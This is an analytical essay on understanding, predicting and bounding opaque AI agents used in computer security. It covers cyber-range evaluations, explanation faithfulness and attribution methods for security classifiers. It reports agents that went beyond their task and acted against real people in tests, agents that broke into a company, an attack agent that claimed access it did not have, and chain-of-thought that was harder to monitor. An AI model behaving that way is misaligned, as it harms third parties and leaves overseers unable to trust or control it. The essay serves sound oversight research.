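# Understanding, predicting and bounding opaque AI agents in computer security, and the limits of explanation

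## What security agents do and why they are opaque

A security agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop to attack or defend computers. It plans, acts, sees the result and acts again. Some agents search programs for flaws that an intruder could use. Some do penetration testing, which means attacking a network with the owner's permission to find its weak points. Others watch a network and respond to break-ins. Criminals and state-backed groups also run agents.

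Older automated tools follow instructions that one programmer wrote and another can read. A modern agent is opaque because its model comes from training, and even the model's builders cannot tell from its parts why it does one thing rather than another. A model can be opaque without being secret. Several companies publish all the numbers that make up their models, so anyone with enough hardware can run them, but the published models are no easier to understand.

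### One run of a defensive agent

Suppose a hospital has an agent watching its office network at night. At 02:14 a sensor raises an alert because a workstation in the billing office has tried to reach forty other machines within a minute. An ordinary program, called the scaffold, passes the alert to the model as text and carries out the commands the model returns. The model first writes a chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers or acts. It notes that an intruder looking for other machines would cause this pattern, but so would a routine inventory by the IT staff. It therefore queries the login records, which show that a maintenance account logged on to the workstation at 02:09 from an address it had never used before. The model writes down the hypothesis that somebody has stolen the maintenance password and checks it by querying the calendar of planned work,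 which is empty for that night. It then issues the command to isolate the workstation, which stays switched on but can exchange data only with the security team's server. The run ends with a short report for the morning shift.

The transcript is the record of the agent's chain of thought, its actions and their results. The hospital has also given the agent a scope, which is the set of targets it may touch and actions it may take. It may read logs everywhere and isolate machines in the offices, but not on the wards. Before giving it access to the real network, careful staff would have tested it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from reaching other systems.

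Scopes and sandboxes sometimes fail. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents internet access in one cyber test so they would have a real attacker's tools. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that in a few runs the agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people, and that AISI paused its riskiest evaluations until it had tightened its controls. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

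The morning shift at the hospital can read the transcript and check each step. The head of security then asks whether the agent would also have isolated the office server that holds the surgeons' schedules if the same alert had come from there. The transcript doesn't show this, because the answer depends on the agent's policy, the learned and unwritten rule by which the agent picks an action in each situation.

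### What an agent can touch

US military doctrine divides cyberspace into three layers, which help in working out what a scope has to cover. The physical layer contains the hardware, the cables and radio links, and their locations. The logical layer contains the programs, data, addresses and connections on that hardware. The persona layer contains the accounts and identities under which people and programs appear. A person may have several of these or share one with others.

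An agent does nearly all its work in the logical layer. Isolating the workstation was a logical action because it left every cable in place. In the persona layer, an agent can log in with an account, lock it, create a new one or write messages in someone's name. It can affect the physical layer only through software that controls equipment, but it can still switch off a server or move a valve in a factory or power station. The Stuxnet worm sabotaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site in this way long before agents existed.

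An agent permitted to act on one layer can affect others. If the hospital's agent locks the maintenance account, it may shut out an engineer who is repairing a generator. Even a network scan, which only checks what machines are running, can do damage. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) points out that a conventional scanner could have catastrophic results in a power plant because the control equipment is easily disrupted. A scope written as a list of network addresses gives little information about these effects.

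### Where the behaviour sits

The scanner in that example is Nessus, a rule-based tool whose behaviour is determined by its program text and a list of known weaknesses. It gives the same output each time it runs, apart from occasional differences caused by unstable targets. Had the hospital relied on a written rule, such as "isolate any office machine that contacts more than thirty others in a minute", the head of security could have answered her own question by reading it. An intruder could also have read the rule and evaded it by contacting thirty or fewer machines a minute. *Automated Cyber Defence* (Vyas, Hannay and colleagues, 2023) argues for agents that learn for roughly this reason, because modern attacks easily get past hard-coded automation.

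Reinforcement learning replaces written rules with trial and error. Researchers build a simulated network, a program that tracks each machine's condition and updates it as an attacker and a defender take turns. The defender's policy is a function π(a | s), which gives the probability of each action a in situation s. A neural network computes this function using a set of numbers called weights. Each game produces a score, called the reward, and training slightly adjusts the weights so that actions that led to higher scores become more probable. This can take millions of games, so researchers run them in simulation because they can't reset a working network that often.

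*The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Oesch, Austria and colleagues, 2024) examines one such simulator, CybORG. The defender sees two entries for each machine: what the attacker did to it in the last turn (nothing, a scan or an exploit) and how far the attacker has taken it over. In training environments like this, the agent can block an address, isolate a machine or restore it to its original state.

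Reading the weights of such an agent does not show why it chooses its actions. Even a small network with two hidden layers of 64 units, covering ten machines and thirty possible actions, has over seven thousand weights. A weight of −0.37, for example, sets how strongly one unit's output counts in another unit's sum, but does not by itself correspond to a decision such as isolating a machine. Almost every weight plays some part in the response to almost every situation, so no single part of the network can be read as the rule for a given situation. One can also feed in a situation and see which action comes out. But if each machine can be in nine conditions, ten machines have about 3.5 billion joint conditions and thirty machines have about 4 × 10²⁸. A computer could work through the first number but not the second, and even a complete list would give the agent's actions without the reasons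 for them.

A buyer who has only an agent's weights also cannot tell what assumptions it was trained under. In CybORG's default setting, the defender sees every move the attacker makes. Oesch and colleagues replaced this with detection odds they considered realistic, such as 50% for a new user account and 5% for a new session, and found that the agent's performance depended heavily on them. Adding a machine or a defensive action also usually meant retraining agents of this type from scratch, and in 2024 Oesch and colleagues wrote that nobody was yet using them in practice.

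The hospital's agent is built on a large language model, as most such agents now are. Its network has billions of weights and learned first to continue text, then to follow instructions and use tools. Given all the text so far, the network computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A program samples one according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The agent generates its chain of thought this way, and then the command to isolate a workstation.

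People can read part of a security agent's behaviour in its scaffold and prompt, but most of what matters is in the model's weights. Happe and colleagues report that Cochise, a research prototype for penetration testing, improved by a factor of 16 to 25 when a newer generation of models became available. They conclude that if someone swaps the model after a tool's release, the tool may do things its author never tested, even though the author's code has not changed.

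Reading these weights fails for the reason that it failed in the small network, and the language model adds a difficulty of its own. In CybORG each input at least has a fixed meaning, for instance "machine 4, taken over". A language model accepts any text at all, and it learned about networks along with everything else, so nobody can point to the block of weights that holds its rules for isolating machines. (Researchers who run experiments on the internal computations do recover something. That is a good deal more work than reading.)

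Happe and colleagues treat opacity and non-determinism together as one of three ways in which agents differ from older tools. The other two are that nobody can say in advance how far an agent's effects will reach or who will be able to use it. They consider the combination of all three new. It seems better, though, to keep opacity and non-determinism apart. A die is random but not opaque, and an operator can remove most of a model's randomness by having the program always take the most probable token, which leaves the model just as opaque as before.

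### What agents could do by the end of 2026

AISI measures how well models can attack networks by using cyber ranges, simulated company networks where a model must chain many steps together. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026. It averaged 22 steps across the ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms.

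AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version of the same model had finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could be luck. But in 3 of 10 attempts the newer version also solved "Cooling Tower", a range built around industrial control equipment that the earlier version had failed to solve. The two versions shared a product name but differed in their weights and capabilities.

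The institute then built Zero Energy, a range with much stronger protections and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The two models succeeded in 11 of 11 and 12 of 12 runs, respectively (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026).

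The task was easier than a real intrusion in several ways. OpenAI's safeguards were off, as was one standard Windows defence for stored passwords. The range had automatic protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to respond. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal services from the start, which the designers had not intended. However, AISI thinks that larger budgets, a better scaffold or a human guide could improve the results, and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes its verdict that the findings are "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a fair description of the models' skill, but the test did not measure their chances against an organisation that is watching and fighting back. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre made the same reservation in remarks carried by Help Net Security, while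 adding that the result was a significant step up.

OpenAI had already come to a similar view of GPT-6 Astra. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) names Astra as the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. A model reaches this level if it can find previously unknown flaws, of every severity, in many hardened real-world critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. The evidence included an attack that began when a browser opened a file and ended with the model's commands running on the host computer. OpenAI was judging its own product, but Zero Energy points to the same conclusion. At release, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reported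 that Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

Agents have also taken part in real attacks. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, an analysis by the AI security testing firm Irregular, says that people set the objectives and an agent built on Anthropic's Claude did most of the intrusion against roughly 30 organisations. It also says the agent worked through thousands of small tasks that each looked like ordinary security work.

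The same agent regularly overstated its results. It claimed access it did not have and presented public information as a discovery, so the attackers had to check its work by hand, which slowed them down. Defenders had a similar problem. The maintainers of cURL, a widely used networking tool, received so many machine-written security reports that the share of valid ones fell from a long-run 15% to 5% in 2025, and they stopped paying for reports. According to Happe and colleagues, the quality has since improved so much that the maintainers now spend hours a day on good reports. Mozilla counted 423 security fixes in its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with a monthly average of 21.5 the year before, and attributed many of the fixes to Claude Mythos Preview.

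The first documented ransomware operation carried out entirely by a language model came in July 2026. But Happe and colleagues find from AI companies' own abuse reports that attackers mostly use models to speed up familiar work and rarely for new kinds of attack. None of these cases involved what some researchers call a highly autonomous cyber-capable agent, which could run a campaign against well-defended networks for weeks or months without supervision and obtain the computers and money to keep itself running.

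Organisations are nevertheless deciding now how much to let agents do, and each decision raises the hospital's question about the surgeons' server. Can people understand such an agent, predict what it will do in a new situation, and bound what it can do? How much of that depends on an explanation, an account of why the agent did something or will do it? If a switch physically cuts the agent off from the wards, the wards are safe from it whatever its weights contain. The hospital has no such switch for the office server, which the agent has permission to isolate.

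## Explaining, understanding, predicting and bounding are different things

The hospital's head of security could settle her question about the surgeons' server in several ways. A researcher might explain to her how the agent decides. She might come to understand the agent well enough to work out the answer herself. A tester might tell her what the agent did in similar situations and predict what it will probably do in this one. Or she could withdraw the agent's permission to isolate that server, and the question would no longer matter. People often ask for one of these when they need another.

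An explanation is an account, in words, numbers or pictures, given to a person of why a system did or will do something. It may be false, and even a true one may make no sense to the person who receives it. A person understands a system to the extent that she can work out, from how it functions, what it would do if the situation or the system were different. A prediction is a statement about what a system will do, and its value depends on how often such statements turn out right, regardless of their basis. A bound is a limit on what an agent can do, regardless of what it computes.

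A prediction is about the agent's actual policy π, for example that π chooses isolation 98% of the time in a certain kind of situation. A bound limits the agent's effects to some set B, whatever its policy is. The bound therefore still holds if a supplier replaces the model, although earlier predictions may become worthless.

### Three invented cases

A firewall is a program that lets network traffic through or blocks it. Suppose the staff of a hospital group have built up one with 40,000 rules over twenty years. Each rule is a readable line, such as "let the pharmacy's computers reach the drug database", and the firewall applies the first rule that matches. An engineer can explain perfectly why it blocked a connection, for example because rule 31,207 matched and no earlier rule did. She can also predict perfectly what it will do with any connection by testing that connection on a copy of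 the firewall. But nobody understands the firewall. An earlier rule can override a later one, so the effect of each rule depends on the others, and 40,000 rules make almost 800 million pairs. No engineer can work out in her head what would break if a technician deleted rule 212. A program that searches for conflicts helps, but it mostly gives the engineers more predictions. The firewall also bounds what every computer behind it can reach, though nobody knows exactly where that bound lies.

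Suppose an analyst finds a program after a break-in and can't explain, understand or predict it. If she runs it on a computer with no network connection of any kind, it still can't send anything over a network. This bound is narrow because it doesn't cover what someone carries away on a memory stick, or what the analyst does after reading something false on the screen.

In the last case, an agent deletes a hospital's appointments database at 03:10. By noon, investigators have shown that the agent mistook the live database for an expired copy with nearly the same name, and that it would not have deleted it under any other name. Their explanation is correct and everyone at the meeting understands what happened, but nobody had predicted the deletion and no bound prevented it.

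A person can also understand a system without being able to predict what it will do. An engineer who knows everything about a roulette wheel still can't predict the next number. Prediction doesn't require understanding either. If the hospital's agent isolated the office machine in 490 of 500 trials, the staff can expect it to do so again without knowing why.

### Where opacity comes from and what disclosure can cure

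In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell traced the opacity of algorithms to secrecy, people's lack of expertise, and the scale and character of machine learning. Secrecy is the easiest to deal with. American courts use a commercial program, COMPAS, to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, infers from its documentation that people could interpret COMPAS if its owner published it, in which case publication would remove the opacity completely.

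The remedy for a lack of expertise is training, or an expert whom the hospital trusts. The hospital's director could have every file and be unable to read any of them, although publication would at least let outside experts examine them. Publishing the model does very little about the opacity that comes from machine learning itself, as is clear from the models that companies already publish.

If suppliers disclose an agent's training conditions as well as its weights, buyers can better predict where it will do badly. But attackers can also read what is published. An intruder with a copy of the hospital's agent can try a thousand variants of an attack on it at home and keep one that it fails to detect, without knowing why that variant works. Publishing the weights may therefore help attackers predict the agent's behavior more than it helps defenders understand it.

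Philosophers of science use a more exact definition of opacity, from *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009). A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements (roughly, those that bear on whether to accept the result). It is essentially opaque to a person whose nature makes it impossible to know them all. Opacity therefore depends on the person and the time. The agent's investigation was opaque to the head of security at 02:14 and much less so once she had read the transcript. The computation behind each word of the transcript is essentially opaque to her, since no human will ever follow all the multiplications.

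How opaque a system is depends largely on which of its elements count as relevant. Humphreys says this varies with the kind of process, and compares it to a step in a mathematical proof that one reader needs and another finds trivial. A large language model is essentially opaque to everyone if every weight is relevant, but if only the facts that made the difference to its decision are relevant, it may be opaque today and become less so with more research.

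Read strictly, the definition also puts the 40,000-rule firewall in the same class as a language model, because nobody knows all the elements of either. Beisbart proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This graded definition is more useful to someone choosing between two systems. In *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, Alvarado (2021) argues that the opacity of some computer simulations and machine-learning processes does not come from the observer's limitations and would remain even if those limitations were remedied.

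### When an explanation supports control

Suppose the agent is about to isolate the surgeons' server and sends the head of security its reasons. The message helps her control the agent if it is faithful to the agent's actual reasoning, she can understand it, it arrives while she can still act, and it lets her predict what the agent would do in other circumstances. A message that fails one of these conditions may still be useful for something else, such as repairing the agent later.

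Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithful explanations, which accurately reflect how a model reached its output, from plausible ones, which convince people. Their example is a program trained on human-written explanations to explain another model's decisions. The program learns to write convincing explanations, but nothing in its training makes them match what the other model computed. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on it.

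Explanations can help people make better decisions without being faithful to how the model works, so better decisions are not a test of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with an invented system that marks the words in a text that supposedly mattered to a model. It marks random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users trust the better-looking explanations and so make better decisions, even though every explanation is false. People also cannot recognise a faithful explanation by reading it, because they would already have to understand the model, and then they would not need the explanation.

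A better test is to delete the inputs that an explanation presents as decisive and see whether the output changes. Another is to check whether someone who has only the input and the explanation can predict what the model will do. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail on some inputs, because an explanation always loses information. They want researchers to measure how faithful a method is and for which inputs. High average faithfulness would not be enough for a security agent, because an intruder can look for the inputs on which the explanation misleads.

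Making an explanation easier to grasp usually makes it less faithful. Rudin writes that explanations of opaque models "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model, and people could use it instead. If an explanation matches the model in 90% of cases, users don't know which 10% to distrust. Even an explanation that closely matches a model's outputs can be wrong about how the model produces them. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS that used race, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race, so a simple model that uses race could reproduce COMPAS's outputs even if COMPAS didn't use race.

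An explanation can leave out nearly everything and still be true, so "must be wrong" goes too far. An example is "The agent isolated the workstation because the login came from a new address." *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* makes the related point that even approximate explanations can improve users' working understanding of a system and the accuracy of doctors who use it.

How soon an explanation is needed depends on the action. The head of security may have a minute to stop the agent from isolating a system, but no time to stop it from deleting data. The explanation of how the database was lost came too late to save it, but could still help protect the next one.

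The transcript of the billing-office case didn't meet the last condition. It didn't show the head of security, for instance, whether an entry in the maintenance calendar would have stopped the agent. Some explanations cover such changes, as when a bank tells a customer that she would have got the loan if she had owed $1,000 less. Rudin warns that such an explanation gives only the smallest change that would reverse the decision, which can differ from person to person. The head of security needs to know how changes an intruder could make would affect the agent. If a false calendar entry would have stopped it, she has to protect the calendar.

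### The argument that explanation fails for capable agents

Several writers doubt that anyone can meet these conditions for a very capable system. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, claims that advanced AIs could not accurately explain some of their decisions, and that people would not understand some of the explanations they could give. Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, make a similar case about military AI. They expect it to devise better plans than people can, with the most inventive plans the hardest to comprehend, so that nobody could fully explain them in the time a commander has. Applied to agents, the argument has these steps:

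1. No person can follow all the steps by which a capable agent arrives at an action.
2. So any account that a person can grasp leaves out some of those steps.
3. In some situations where much is at stake, every such account leaves out steps that make a difference to what the agent does.
4. People cannot find out in time which situations these are.
5. People can control what an agent does in a situation only if they have an explanation that meets the four conditions.
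6. Therefore there are high-stakes situations in which people cannot control a capable agent, and they cannot recognise them in time to keep the agent out.

Hardly anyone would dispute the first two steps for a large language model. They don't establish much by themselves. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) defines unexplainability as the impossibility of an explanation that is "both 100% accurate and comprehensible". If complete accuracy means including every step, this is already true of a weather forecast. An explanation can leave out a billion multiplications that made no difference to the outcome. (Yampolskiy also offers his two claims as impossibility results, which need an examination of their own.)

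The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 3, that the omitted steps sometimes matter. Hill and Blair take their evidence from games. In 2016 AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a mistake but that proved pivotal. *Scope and Sense of Explainability for AI-Systems* (Leventi-Peetz, Östreich and colleagues, 2021) uses the same move to argue that people would waste much of AI's potential if they refused every solution they didn't thoroughly comprehend. But it adds that people called the move ingenious in retrospect. Experts may see the point of a move clearly afterwards even if they missed it beforehand.

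In computer security, a flaw is often much harder to find than to verify. An engineer may need weeks to find a flaw in a browser, but any competent colleague can confirm it by running a short program that exploits it. Rudin distinguishes between explaining how a model works and explaining how the world works. When an AI agent finds the flaw, the exploit does only the second. The colleague understands the browser better, but she doesn't know why the agent looked where it did, or whether it found other flaws and left them out of its report.

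Hill and Blair themselves suggest a way to challenge premise 4, that people can't tell in time when an explanation misleads them. Artillery crews fire only when independent calculations of the same shot agree. In the same way, several separately developed AIs could work on the same problem, and a human could step in when they disagree. This should catch errors that only one model makes. It is less convincing against an intruder, because models trained on much the same text may share a weakness, in which case they would all agree and no human would step in.

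Premise 5 is false as stated. The analyst controlled whether the program on the disconnected computer reached other machines, even though nobody could explain the program. Security staff also rely on being able to limit a program without explaining it when they practise least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. But a bound doesn't determine what the agent does within it. The hospital's agent has permission to isolate the office server, so the staff still need an explanation of that choice, a good prediction of it, or a person who approves each isolation.

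### Replies from courts and hospitals

Rudin would avoid the problem by not using an opaque model for a high-stakes decision where an interpretable one performs as well. She thinks this is usually possible when the data consist of meaningful quantities in a table. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three if-then rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicts arrests about as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. In her work on failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The program behind the three rules looks for the list f that minimises

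(share of past cases that f gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules in f).

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule must reduce error by at least one percentage point to be included. For a yes-or-no decision, the list can never exceed fifty rules, because always giving the more common answer needs no rules and is wrong at most half the time. This limit doesn't apply to the 40,000-rule firewall, which was built without such a penalty.

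Part of a defensive agent's work suits this approach. The decision to isolate a machine, for example, might depend on how many others it contacted, how old the account is and whether anyone had planned work for that night. Rudin's evidence doesn't extend to reading unfamiliar logs or finding flaws in programs, and it is hard to imagine a short list of rules doing either. Jacovi and Goldberg add that calling a model "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs to be tested.

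An intruder could also study the published rules. Rudin responds to the general worry about gaming by arguing that a system people can game was probably badly designed. Raising one's credit score, for example, should require becoming more creditworthy. This argument only partly applies here, because an intruder can stay under the hospital's limit of thirty machines a minute and still attack it. But he then needs at least a hundred minutes to try 3,000 machines, and the defenders can use that time. A public rule may well protect the hospital better than a secret one if the public rule is harder to evade.

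Another view, which comes from medicine, is that a proven record can be enough. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Surgeons had a clear theory of why they should remove as much tissue as possible in breast cancer, but trials eventually refuted it. If an opaque system diagnoses better than an interpretable one, insisting on the interpretable one harms patients. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* quotes the charge that this insistence is a "lethal prejudice" and replies that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate opaque ones. Blackman reviews the medical debate and finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. That case would also apply to the hospital's security agent, which isolates machines at night without asking.

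A record of success supports predictions about similar cases. Suppose the hospital's agent overlooks one intrusion pattern in a thousand. It would catch 99.9% of intruders if they picked patterns at random, but an intruder who finds the overlooked pattern will use it every time, and the agent will never catch him. Medicine has a milder form of this problem, since bacteria that happen to resist an antibiotic spread, but without anyone choosing the weakness they exploit. The medical argument therefore works better for accidents and routine alerts than for deliberate attacks.

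Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, think that critics hold machines to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. There is strong evidence that people are less transparent than they seem. Kovite (2019), in *I, Black Box*, describes an experiment in which students memorised pairs of words. Those who had learned "ocean-moon" named Tide as a detergent about twice as often as the others, but none of them mentioned the pair when they explained their answer. In another experiment, people chose the more attractive of two faces and were sometimes then given the wrong photograph. They noticed only a quarter of the time, and otherwise readily justified a choice they had not made. Young (2022) reports that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think people object more to opaque algorithms than to human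 decision-makers because they wrongly believe they understand human decisions.

Kovite, a military lawyer, concludes that an AI that could really explain itself might be easier to correct than a soldier. Her conclusion depends on research into explainable AI succeeding, so it gives no reason to trust the explanations agents offer now.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, the philosopher Scott Hill accepts that people are opaque but denies that this by itself justifies opaque AI. He argues that human opacity is stable, much the same in everyone and relatively safe, whereas AI systems change quickly, differ widely and may reach decisions that no human would. This difference matters in practice when an intruder is trying to deceive the defenders. Analysts fall for forged messages and urgent phone calls, but organisations have known this for decades and have built procedures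 to guard against it, such as requiring a second person to approve a large change. A trick that works on one copy of an AI agent will probably work on every copy, in every hospital that runs it, whereas an analyst's colleague may not fall for the trick that fooled her.

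## Explanations that point to inputs and learned rules

The most common explanation of an opaque model's decision is an attribution, which gives each input a share of the credit for the output. For an alert about a workstation, the shares might be 0.6 for a login from a new address, 0.3 for contact with forty machines and 0.1 for the time of night. Another kind of explanation is a small set of rules that reproduces most of the model's outputs. Both kinds come from work on classifiers, models that sort things into classes such as harmless and malicious files. Researchers have since tried them on agents.

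### How attribution divides the credit

An attribution method compares the actual input with a baseline, an input in which the signals count as absent. It measures how the output changes as signals go from absent to present, and turns the changes into one number per signal. Assigning these numbers is difficult because the effect of one signal usually depends on which others are present.

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley solved a problem of the same form, which was how to divide winnings fairly among players who earned them together. Let N be the set of all n signals, and let v(S) be the model's output when only the signals in S are present. The Shapley value of signal i is

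φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i. The second bracket is what signal i adds to the signals in S. The first is the probability that exactly those signals come before i if all the signals arrive in random order. A signal's share is therefore its average contribution over all possible orders.

Suppose signal A is a login from a new address and signal B is contact with many machines. An AND detector raises an alert only if both are present, and an OR detector raises one if either is. When both are present, both detectors output 1. If the signals are added one at a time, the second signal raises the AND detector's output from 0 to 1, and the first raises the OR detector's. Each signal comes first in one of the two possible orders and second in the other, so averaging over the orders gives A and B one half each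 in both detectors. But an intruder who hides signal A prevents the AND detector's alert and has no effect on the OR detector's. A head of security who receives only the two halves can't tell which detector she has.

Other methods have the same problem. Any method whose shares add up to the output, and which treats interchangeable signals alike, has to give one half to each. Integrated gradients, a widely used method, moves the input in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual input x and adds up the slopes of the output f along the way:

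rᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

If we write the AND detector as ab and the OR detector as a + b − ab, the slopes are α and 1 − α, and both integrals equal ½. A cruder method uses only the slope at the actual input, which gives each signal 1 in the AND detector and 0 in the OR detector. These values correctly show whether removing one signal would stop the alert, but the zeros also suggest that neither signal contributed to the OR detector's alert.

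Also reporting the interaction between A and B distinguishes the detectors, because v({A,B}) − v({A}) − v({B}) + v(∅) is +1 for AND and −1 for OR. But a file scanner with 135 inputs has 9,045 such pairs, more than anyone will read. Even Shapley values alone take a lot of computation, since thirty signals have over a billion combinations, so programs estimate the values from a sample.

### What tests on security classifiers found

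*Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) compared six attribution methods on four security classifiers. Two of the classifiers detect malicious Android apps, one detects malicious PDF files and one finds flaws in program code. All four are small by current standards, with four to six layers.

Integrated gradients, the plain slope and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) need the model's weights. LRP passes the output back through the network and keeps the total credit constant at each layer. LIME, SHAP and LEMNA only need to query the model. They blank out inputs at random, record the outputs and fit a simpler model to the results. SHAP weights the queries so that the fitted numbers approximate Shapley values.

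To measure faithfulness, Warnecke and colleagues deleted the inputs that a method ranked highest and recorded how quickly the classifier lost its original answer. They also ran each method three times on the same files and compared the top-ranked inputs. These are their averages over the four classifiers:

| Method | Needs the weights | Score after deletion (lower is better) | Overlap between runs |
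|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | yes | 0.431 | 1.000 |
| LRP | yes | 0.454 | 1.000 |
| LIME | no | 0.582 | 0.353 |
| Plain slope | yes | 0.600 | 1.000 |
| LEMNA | no | 0.702 | 0.289 |
| SHAP | no | 0.823 | 0.279 |

The methods that only query the model depend on random sampling, so their explanations change from run to run. On the classifier that reads raw Android code, two runs of SHAP shared less than 1% of their top fifty inputs. A hospital that rents its detector from a supplier and never sees the weights can use only these less reliable methods.

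The query-based methods also often failed to explain why a classifier had called something harmless, because they need some of the altered copies to land in the opposite class. Blanking out parts of a harmless app rarely makes it look malicious, though it easily makes a malicious app look harmless. For one of the Android classifiers, only 31% of the harmless apps met the researchers' threshold of 5% of copies in the opposite class. After a break-in, an analyst is most likely to ask why the detector let a program through, and these methods may give her an empty explanation.

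The better methods found real faults. The PDF classifier was 99.4% accurate, but it relied heavily on whether a file contained JavaScript, as 88% of the malicious files and only about 6% of the harmless ones did. An attacker might get past it by avoiding or disguising the JavaScript. The classifier also gave weight to the number of US-letter-sized boxes in a document, which has no obvious connection with security. The flaw finder gave weight to semicolons and brackets. In other cases the attributions identified relevant code. For the GoldDream family of Android malware, they picked out instructions in the function that intercepts text messages and phone calls.

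*SoK* (2022) later compared explanation methods on three security applications and likewise found that those which work backwards through the network are effective. It also found problems with using the explanations and acting on them.

Rules can expose the same kind of fault across a whole model. A researcher feeds the model many inputs, records its outputs and trains a small decision tree to reproduce them. She can then read the tree from the top to see which features it tests first. In 2022, Jacobs and colleagues extracted such trees from published network-security models and found that the models often relied on shortcuts, features of the training data that happened to separate attacks from normal traffic. An accuracy score on data from the same source can't reveal a shortcut, because the shortcut works there too.

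A tree is good at finding rules that affect many decisions but often misses rare ones. If the hospital's detector overlooks one rare intrusion pattern, a tree that leaves out this exception still agrees with the detector almost every time. Anyone who keeps the tree small enough to read will probably cut the branch that shows the exception.

### Conflicting, manipulated and uninformative attributions

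One of the code samples in the study by Warnecke and colleagues fills a space with 100 characters and then copies them into a space that holds 50. The classifier correctly reported a flaw. Integrated gradients attributed this result to the command that fills the first space. LIME attributed it to the copy command and counted the fill command as evidence against a flaw. A programmer would probably prefer LIME's explanation, since the copying causes the overflow. But a plausible explanation could still be wrong about what the classifier used. The deletion test doesn't show which explanation is more accurate either, because the two methods had almost the same average score on this classifier (0.574 and 0.571).

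Methods sometimes disagree because they measure different things, as the plain slope and the Shapley value do for the two detectors. In those cases, an analyst could choose the method that fits her question. Choosing between methods doesn't help when the same method gives different results from run to run.

People can also manipulate explanations. Slack and colleagues showed that the altered inputs LIME and SHAP send to a model look unlike real data, so a dishonest supplier can hide a model's bias by making it behave well on those inputs and badly on real cases. Other researchers changed inputs to produce any explanation they wanted without changing the output, or to make the model err while its explanation still looked normal. Warnecke and colleagues conclude that none of the six methods is robust, but note that the attacks need access to parts of the system and that several were designed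 for images, where tiny changes go unnoticed. The same changes to a malicious program could stop it from running. At present, the supplier seems more likely than an intruder to manipulate explanations, because the supplier already has access. A hospital that has the model's weights can avoid the trick against LIME and SHAP by computing integrated gradients itself.

Even when everyone is honest, some attribution methods can do no better than random guessing at some questions about how a model behaves, such as whether the output would rise or fall if one input changed slightly. Bilodeau and colleagues proved this for most neural networks and for methods that are complete, meaning that the shares assigned to the inputs add up to the change in output, and linear, meaning that the attribution for a sum of two models is the sum of their attributions. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

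The reason is easiest to see in a detector with one input, the number of machines a workstation contacts in a minute. Suppose its score is 0 for no machines and 0.9 for forty. A complete attribution method must assign the whole 0.9 to that input, whether the score is still rising at forty or peaked at thirty-five and is now falling. The attribution therefore doesn't show whether an intruder would lower the score by contacting one machine fewer. Running the detector with a count of thirty-nine would show this directly.

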